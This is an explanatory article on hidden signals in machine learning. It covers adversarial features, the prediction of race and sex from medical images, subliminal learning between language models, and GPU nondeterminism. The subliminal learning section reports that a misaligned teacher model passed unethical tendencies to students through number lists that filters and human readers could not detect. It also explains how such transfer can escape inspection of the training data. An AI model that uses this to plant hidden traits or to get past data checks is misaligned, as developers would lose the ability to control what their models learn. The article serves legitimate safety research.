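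Ilyas and colleagues tried a more direct approach, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and reported that it resisted attacks fairly well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network scored 42.2% under attacks of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it scored only 2.0%. It had apparently learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed not to contain them. Li and colleagues also found little robustness in such networks when they used a stronger attack. Removing non-robust features from the pictures is therefore much less effective than penalising the network for using them.

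More recent work has not closed the gap between networks and people on metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which represent objects and the links between them. It also reviews the 2023 experiments and concludes that adversarial training helped most but that no training strategy fully closed the gap.

None of these experiments covers the largest vision-language models of 2026, but more data may not have solved the problem. Training on many more pictures makes networks better at recognising unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. But in Feather and colleagues' comparison, networks that were better at recognising unusual images did not have more recognisable metamers (*ρ* = −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

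## Reading race from X-rays and sex from retinal photographs

Neural networks have detected information in chest X-rays and retinal photographs that specialists did not know was there. These are ordinary medical images, not ones altered to fool a network. Some of the useful patterns may be as faint as the non-robust features in everyday photographs, but others are large enough to measure by hand.

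Researchers usually score such networks by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, each covering more than 50,000 patients. On new patients from the same collection, the AUC was mostly 0.97 or higher. On a different collection, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 in the paper's summary and from 0.914 to 0.983 in the detailed results. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

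The researchers define race as a social, political and legal category. No single physical trait corresponds to it, so a network has to rely on features that differ on average between people who identify as different races. To test whether one obvious feature explained the network's predictions, they gave simple models several candidate features but not the images.

| Information given to the simple model | AUC for race | AUC from the pictures |
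|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most | 0.97–0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most | above 0.95 |

None of these facts, as the hospitals recorded them, can explain the networks' performance. The networks also did well among patients of similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and on X-rays with no reported disease (0.91 to 0.95). They would have failed on these patients if they had only detected that one group was heavier or sicker.

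Body build is harder to rule out than body-mass index, because the index is a single number calculated from height and weight, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. A network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group reached only 0.75. This may be because disease matters more than the other checks suggest, or because the balancing left too few X-rays to learn from.

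Weak cues can also add up. Suppose a cue follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a *d* of 0.18, and an AUC of 0.97 to a *d* of 2.66. Combining *n* independent cues of equal strength multiplies *d* by √*n*. A network could therefore reach 0.97 with about 220 cues as weak as body-mass index, or about 45 as strong as the diagnoses. Real cues overlap, so it would need more of them, but none has to be strong enough for a radiologist to notice.

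Gichoya and colleagues also altered the pictures to find out where the information was:

- Average bone density differs between groups, and bone is bright on an X-ray. With the brightest values cut off, networks still reached about 0.95. Dense bone is therefore unlikely to be the main cue, though the researchers concede that some bone may have remained visible.
- They divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one part made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as all of it. This rules out dependence on a single organ or on a marker in the corner of the film.
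- They reduced the resolution. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels and then fell, but even pictures of 4 × 4 pixels gave better results than chance.
- A low-pass filter keeps broad variations in brightness and removes fine detail, and networks coped with it until the pictures were extremely blurred. A high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks still performed well on high-pass pictures in which the radiologists on the team could not even tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

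The filter results show that a network can predict race from images without recognisable anatomy. Engineers also cannot remove the information about race by filtering out one kind of detail, because the other kind also contains it.

Another possible cue is the way hospital staff take the picture. Networks trained on X-rays from a single machine or a single hospital still predicted race, so differences in which hospitals each group attends cannot be the whole explanation. Exposure, positioning, or whether patients were well enough to stand could still differ between groups on the same machine. Gichoya and colleagues say that two of the hospitals imaged all patients by the same process, "presumably independently of race", and their argument depends heavily on that presumption. Good performance at other hospitals rules out purely local habits, but hospitals may share some habits. A stronger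 test would compare X-rays taken with matching settings.

### Heart scans and confounders

Ultrasound videos of the heart gave much weaker results. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on about 100,000 videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AUC for race was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on more videos of the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60.

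The researchers conclude that race prediction did not generalise well. But the AUC for sex also fell at the new hospital, from 0.93 to 0.85, so some loss was to be expected. The clearer difference between the two tasks is that race prediction was weak at both hospitals.

The researchers then showed how a confounder, a trait such as sex that is unevenly distributed between racial groups in the data, could make a network appear to identify race well. They selected patients so that, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. A network that identified sex perfectly would then be right about race 80% of the time without having learned anything else. As they varied the imbalance in age or sex, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The highest value was about as high as the AUC for age or sex itself.

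In this experiment, sex is a shortcut that helps only if the test patients are unbalanced in the same way. Real data contain many smaller imbalances. A simple model given only the Cedars-Sinai patients' other illnesses did about as well as the video network, reaching 0.62.

This does not show that the X-ray networks used the same shortcuts. The confounders that Gichoya and colleagues measured reached only 0.65 when combined, far below the networks' performance. Duffy and colleagues also say their findings may not extend to other types of medical image.

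The two results may differ because the pictures show different parts of the body. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied magnetic resonance images of the heart, which also show the surrounding chest. All the images came from one scanner. The volunteers, matched for age and sex, were 218 Black and 218 White people, so guessing their race would be right 50% of the time.

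| What the network received | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Experts' outlines of the heart chambers | 74.2% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

Most of the information was outside the heart. Lee and colleagues made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network. The strongest area was an image artefact in 50% of the images, a part of the body other than the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and the heart in only 6%. An artefact can still carry information about the body, because one common type repeats the layers of skin and fat as faint echoes across the picture. The study used only one scanner, so differences between scanners cannot explain these results.

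The low score for cropped images may understate how well race can be predicted from the heart, because cropping removes the heart's position in the chest. The outlines keep that position, and they alone gave 74.2%. Even so, these results help explain why ultrasound videos, which concentrate on the heart, contain less information about race than chest X-rays. They also support the suspicion that body build matters in X-rays in ways that body-mass index does not capture.

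Gichoya and colleagues cite a conflicting earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which reached an AUC of only 0.66 using 1,296 X-rays from another hospital. They suggest that the way Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other collections may have lowered its performance. The small number of X-rays is at least as plausible a reason, because the number of training pictures matters so much for retinal photographs.

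When a category is social, it is difficult to sort these cues into confounders and genuine ones. If fat distribution or illness differs between groups because of living conditions or access to care, the difference in the images is real, but it is also a result of how society treats people. Duffy and colleagues warn that careless reports of race prediction could spread the false idea that races are biologically distinct.

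### Sex in retinal photographs

Sex is a simpler case because many organs differ physically between men and women. Still, Poplin and colleagues surprised ophthalmologists in 2018 by reporting an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from photographs of the retina. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93 using an automated Google service that required no programming.

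The number of training pictures makes a large difference. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, list Poplin's network with about 1.8 million training pictures and Korot's with about 174,000. Networks trained on 1,700 to 3,300 pictures reached only 0.60 to 0.75. Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, which belongs to this last group, on diabetic patients, with men and women matched for age, ethnicity, severity of eye disease and long-term blood sugar. It still reached 0.75, so differences in these factors are unlikely to be the main explanation.

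Korot and colleagues' network was right on 86.5% of new photographs from the collection it had learned from, but on 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital. The drop came mostly from the many Moorfields patients with disease affecting the fovea. Accuracy was 69.4% for them and 85.4% for the rest, almost as high as in the original collection.

Other researchers tried to find out what the networks were using. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network that identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. One hypothesis was that the network detected a patchwork pattern in women's retinas. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell randomly switches one off, which might create such a pattern. The researchers tested the network on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have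 a single X chromosome and so cannot have this patchwork. The network classified 33 as female, so it was not relying on the patchwork.

They then covered one small area of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. In 80% of the 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, strongly affected the score. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between blood vessels there differed between men and women.

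A Japanese team had reached a similar conclusion without a deep network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) describes 54 measurements, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at several points. A simple statistical model that combined such measurements had reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Two very different methods pointed to the vessel angles, which is good evidence that this feature belongs to the eye and is not an artefact of how networks process pictures.

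Yamashita and colleagues also photographed 109 children every year. The AUC was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5 years, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The value below 0.5 shows how imprecise such a small study is, but the rise fits the start of puberty. By 11.5, the girls' retinas tended to be greener and bluer than the boys', with arteries closer to the fovea.

Even at that age, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and two or three would be expected to by chance. The boys' and girls' values overlapped on all five. The prediction came from combining many small differences, and the calculation for X-rays also suggests that this is possible.

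### Teaching people what the network found

Before 2018, ophthalmologists had no reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from a retina, because it was already in the patient's records. Their inability to do it therefore did not show that the difference was invisible.

Dieck and colleagues tested this with an online quiz. They explained the vessel angles and other visible features, gave people 50 practice photographs with immediate feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. About 210 people finished the quiz. (The paper's subgroups, 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, add up to 220.) Participants averaged 54% correct, slightly but significantly better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

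The best participants scored about 70%, which is also about what the luckiest of 210 people would score by guessing on 50 photographs each. But fifty practice photographs are very little training, so the quiz mainly shows that a short explanation isn't enough.

More thorough training worked better. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an account from a Canadian research institute, describes how Ipek Oruç and her team examined how a network classified sex in retinal images. The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features it had found. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 2.63, which measures the improvement relative to the variation in scores rather than how many photographs they classified correctly.

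People missed part of the information because nobody had learned to look for it. Training helped the ophthalmologists without any special instrument, so their eyes were already good enough to see that part. But lack of training probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the best networks. Some features may be too faint to notice. Even a person who could see all 54 of Yamashita's features would struggle to measure them and add them up with the right weights, which is trivial for a computer, and more practice might not overcome that.

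Which explanation applies to race in X-rays is much less clear. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that the task is almost impossible, but they did not train radiologists with labelled examples and feedback. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) say more cautiously in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that expert radiologists cannot do it, or at least are not trained to. The high-pass pictures suggest that some of the information is too faint for people to notice in a normal X-ray. People might be able to learn to use the coarse information, but only a training experiment could settle that.

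### Whether diagnostic models use what they encode

A network trained to diagnose disease might also learn to detect race or sex, and these traits might influence its diagnoses. This is the practical worry, since most hospitals have no use for a network that predicts the traits themselves. A network encodes a trait if someone can recover the trait from its representation of the image, and uses the trait if its answer depends on it.

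Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race. They replaced its final layer with a new one and trained that layer to predict race, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The modified network could predict race, and they warned that such networks might rely on race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues object that the test cannot show such reliance, because the original final layer may ignore the information that the new one extracts.

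Suppose, for example, that the representation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the final layer calculates the disease score as *a* + *b*. Suppose also that *a* − *b* is positive for patients in one group and negative for those in the other. A patient with the numbers 3 and 1 and a patient with 1 and 3 both have a disease score of 4, although anyone with access to the representation can tell which group each belongs to. If the final layer used *a* alone, the scores would be 3 and 1, and the two patients could receive different diagnoses.

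Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately. They took six general-purpose image models and about 231,000 X-rays from one Boston hospital, and tested 24 patient traits in four steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier to detect each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from a model's representation.
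2. They calculated how much of each number in the representation a trait could predict by a linear formula.
3. They subtracted that part.
4. They trained the classifier again and measured how much its AUC fell.

| Trait | AUC for recovering the trait | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

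The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it barely changed the findings. Removing heart failure had the largest effect, probably because heart failure causes visible changes, such as an enlarged heart, that overlap with the findings. The correlation between a trait and a finding among the hospital's patients explained about half of the variation in these results, while how strongly the models encoded the trait explained very little.

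The classifiers were still not equally accurate for all four racial groups. On average, the AUC differed by 0.069 between the best and worst groups, and removing race from the representation hardly changed this. Part of that difference is noise, since chance alone would produce a gap between the best and worst groups, especially when some groups are small. The groups' average AUCs were much closer together, between 0.752 and 0.767. But the result suggests that engineers cannot make such a classifier fairer just by deleting race from its representation.

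The method removes only what a linear formula can predict, so a more flexible program could still recover sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers also left the image models unchanged and trained only simple classifiers on top, whereas developers often retrain the whole model for a medical task, which gives it more opportunity to start using a trait.

In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 fully trained diagnostic networks on each of two X-ray collections. They used an image generator to produce new versions of a patient's X-ray that were meant to change only the features associated with race. If a network's diagnosis depended on the version, they concluded that it was using those features. They then grouped the networks by how consistent their answers were. For four of the five diagnoses, some networks were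 fairly consistent and others weren't, but for the fifth, fluid around the lungs, every network fell into the less consistent groups.

A plausible reason is that taking race into account could slightly improve a network's predictions. In the data that Glocker and colleagues studied, which came from the same two collections, fluid around the lungs was less common in X-rays of Black patients than of White patients (33% against 41% in one collection, and 16% against 27% in the other).

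Ma and colleagues' evidence also has weaknesses. Their test wrongly flagged about 15% of the most consistent networks. Nobody can photograph the same patient as a member of another race, so the generated pictures can't be checked against real ones. If the generator also altered body build or signs of disease, a change in diagnosis would not prove that the network relied on race.

The two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether losing a trait made a simple classifier less accurate on average, while Ma and colleagues measured whether a network's answers changed. A network's answers can depend on race even if removing race would barely lower its accuracy, because other features can replace race when the network is retrained. A small loss of accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a particular network in a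 hospital does not use race.

A doctor can check a network's diagnosis of fluid around the lungs by looking for the fluid on the X-ray. If it is plainly there, it hardly matters what else influenced the network. In a borderline case, race-related features may have tipped the score, and the doctor would not find this out by looking at the X-ray again. A heatmap would not settle the matter either, because, as Delavari and colleagues caution, such maps show which areas influenced a network but not which features in those areas it used.

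Hospitals can find such problems by comparing results across many patients. When Kim and colleagues set a cut-off for reporting a finding, false-positive rates differed between age groups and between racial groups by 0.14 to 0.17. A positive result may therefore be more reliable for one group than for another, and a hospital that measured these rates for its own patients could tell its doctors about the difference. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking performance by race, sex and age, and recording patients' self-reported race in imaging datasets where possible. A hospital that deleted race from its records could no longer check performance by race, even though its networks could still detect race from the X-rays.

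## Traits passed between models through unrelated numbers

A language model can acquire a trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a model that had been told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. People can easily read the numbers, unlike a faint pattern in an X-ray that a radiologist might overlook, but reading them reveals nothing about owls.

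### The experiment and its controls

Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model, which is a cheap way to build a new model. This is called distillation. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused Cloud's code with few changes. Their version works as follows:

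1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. They collect 30,000 answers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
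4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They train a control student in the same way, on numbers from a model that never had the instruction.
6. They ask both students to name their favourite animal.

The control is needed because training on numbers can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to owls. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

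Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. The students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that she suspected the filters had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot tell better than chance which ones go with a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control's, and it reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

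An AUC of 0.53 is close to chance for a single list, but a student trains on thousands. That AUC corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, and by the formula for combining weak cues in X-rays, 10,000 independent lists would multiply this difference by 100. So if the 0.53 is not a fluke, the two complete sets of numbers could be easy to tell apart even though individual lists are not.

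### The theorem about a small training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, the student's weights cannot move against the direction of the teacher's step. They usually move partly in that direction, so the student acquires some of the trait.

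A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why. Suppose its liking for owls is *u* + 2*v* and the number it writes is *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like owls changes each weight in proportion to its influence on that liking, say *u* by 0.1 and *v* by 0.2. The liking rises by 0.5 and the number by 0.3. The student learns only to match the number, which both weights affect equally, so training raises each weight by 0.15. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 0.45.

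If the number were *u* − *v*, the teacher's number would fall by 0.1. The student would match it by lowering *u* by 0.05 and raising *v* by 0.05, and its liking would still rise, by 0.05. Multiplying the teacher's change in each weight by the student's and adding the results measures how far the two steps agree. In both examples the sum is half the square of the change in the teacher's number, so it cannot be negative.

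The guarantee fails if the student's internals differ from the teacher's. If the student's liking for owls were *u* − 2*v*, copying the rise of 0.3 in *u* + *v* would lower that liking by 0.15. In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on all the others, so different starting weights can cause this kind of failure.

The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, received only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs.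 It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

At 78% of training steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student very slightly towards recognising digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Hickok's objection cannot explain this result, because random noise contains no references to digits that a filter could have missed. It could still apply to some results with language models.

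### How much the starting model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed mainly between copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They also found that the student learns a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector inside the teacher but left the instruction in place, almost none of the preference passed through the teacher's numbers.

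On this account, the vector makes the teacher write about owls and also changes which numbers it picks, in ways that have no meaning. The filter removes references to owls but leaves the changes to the numbers. Another model represents owls by a different vector, which would change its numbers differently, so learning that vector would barely help it match the teacher's numbers. This also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and none of these preferences passed to a student.

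However, a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many pairs of small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
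|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The theorem allows for transfer between different models, because it shows that a shared starting point is enough, not that it is required. Most of the cross-model effects are small, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. By contrast, the faint image patterns that fool one network often fool separately trained ones too.

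### The dispute over LoRA

Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers, *r* is their shared narrow dimension, called the rank, and *α* scales the addition. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

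In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and also tried full fine-tuning, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at middle ranks and weakened again at high ranks. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they fully fine-tuned three models.

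The system prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained students with a prompt that called them ChatGPT. At the best LoRA rank, 97.9% of the students' answers mentioned wolves with that prompt at test time, but only 0.9% did with Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with the usual prompt, switching off the LoRA addition at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues leave open the central question of why correcting a model's predictions of digits should change its favourite animal. They also don't know why the LoRA rank needed differs between animals, or why only some models are susceptible. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the team could not check whether Cloud's results with GPT models depended on LoRA.

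Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that Nief's team had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. Models trained at low ranks need larger steps, and with a suitable learning rate they acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. Models trained at high ranks or with full fine-tuning needed more data, whatever the learning rate. With 250,000 examples the effect appeared at every LoRA rank, and as the number rose to a million, the effect under full fine-tuning approached the same strength. Training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than training 40 times on 10,000.

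Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, and Kitkana and Arora's digit network did not use LoRA, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is too strong. LoRA seems to make the effect appear with much less data, which still matters in practice because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA.

Other replications support Nief's description of the effect as fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen but found it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In Qwen, training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%, but students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's preferred animal less often than the control did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that the effect's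 strength differed greatly among 30 traits.

### Whether this counts as perception

When the effect occurs, the student registers a pattern in the functional sense, because its weights and later answers vary with the teacher's trait. But perception normally means responding to something present, and the student registers the pattern only through training on thousands of lists of numbers, with no noticeable response to any single list. The kittens raised among vertical stripes are a partial parallel, since their experience also changed their brain wiring, but they could presumably also see each stripe.

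The student receives the numbers as ordinary text that people can also read, without any sensor or special hardware. A person with a computer might find that one teacher wrote certain numbers slightly too often. But the link between those numbers and owls lies in the weights of a particular model, so better eyesight or closer attention would not reveal it.

The training can also change how a model represents pictures. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained student copies of a vision-language model on numbers alone and then showed them 160 unrelated images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of those images shifted towards the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of other animals or colours. The part of the model that first processes images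 had not changed.

For the traits tested this way, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or had only been told to think about it. So the number lists mainly passed on the concept, and were much less reliable at passing on an attitude to it.

### What reading the training data can miss

Someone who checked all 10,000 lists by eye would find only numbers and might reasonably approve them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by meaning may not be enough to control which traits a student model picks up.

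Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Counting how often each number appears might therefore reveal a biased teacher in one family of models and miss most of the signal in another, and it would not identify the trait in either.

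Some forms of distillation leave an inspector even less to find in the training text. In one that Tang and colleagues tested, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. The researchers screened the text for mentions of bears, yet a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. An inspector would have to examine the probabilities, because the teacher wrote none of the text.

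Testing the finished student is more direct but can also miss a trait. A tester who used the wrong system prompt with Nief's students would have seen almost no sign of wolves. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was already rising. Measuring probabilities under several prompts would catch more, provided the tester knew which trait to look for.

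Developers with access to the weights can also compare a student's weights with the original model's. Amjith and colleagues did this and translated the difference into words, which identified the trait of nearly every student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a way to suppress a trait during training by limiting how far the student moves in a monitored direction, but the developer has to choose that direction in advance.

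Developers can also record which model wrote each set of training data and avoid using that data to train students that share the model's starting weights. In most of the experiments with number lists, this would have greatly weakened the transfer. The precaution is less dependable when the teacher supplies probabilities. In 13 of Tang and colleagues' 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different starting model passed on more of its preference for bears than one built from the student's own.

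## The same model on different chips

A trained network may answer the same question differently after it is copied to another computer, even if every weight is identical. Because the weights and the input are the same, any difference has to come from how the chip and its software do the arithmetic.

Most of the evidence concerns language models running on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to its answer and repeats. Chat services usually choose the token partly at random. Researchers can make the model always choose the most probable token by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Even then, repeated runs often don't match exactly.

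### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and they round after each operation. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only even numbers, so the result of adding 256, 1 and 1 depends on the grouping:

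- (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way.
- 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, because 2 and 258 are both exact.

Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers doesn't change the total. Floating-point addition is not, because computers round the results. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, so it gives 258 for both (256 + 1) + 1 and 256 + (1 + 1), but it still rounds numbers that need more digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes adding eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

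Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums. To add 100 numbers quickly, a GPU might split them into five groups of 20, add each group on a separate core, and then combine the five results. Splitting the numbers differently changes where rounding occurs, which can change the last digits of the total.

### Why the order changes

The routines that language models use to produce answers rarely let timing decide the order in which a chip adds numbers. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes variation caused by timing as uncommon. Even so, a common explanation for differing results is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes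 the order of addition to this kind of scheduling.

The usual cause is the number of requests that a server handles together, called the batch size. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the order of addition can therefore change between runs of the same request. The last digits of one person's results depend on how busy the server is, although no text passes between users.

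Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Changing the chip adds another source of variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) that the software selects different routines for different generations of NVIDIA chip. The chips' tensor cores, circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, also round intermediate results in ways that differ between generations and that NVIDIA does not document.

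### How a near-tie changes a long answer

A rounding difference matters only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it produced "have" instead. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two answers can then diverge further.

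For two candidates, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between their raw scores. A small shift *δ* in *d* changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. If *δ* is 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by 1.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.06. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern in four models. Over 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

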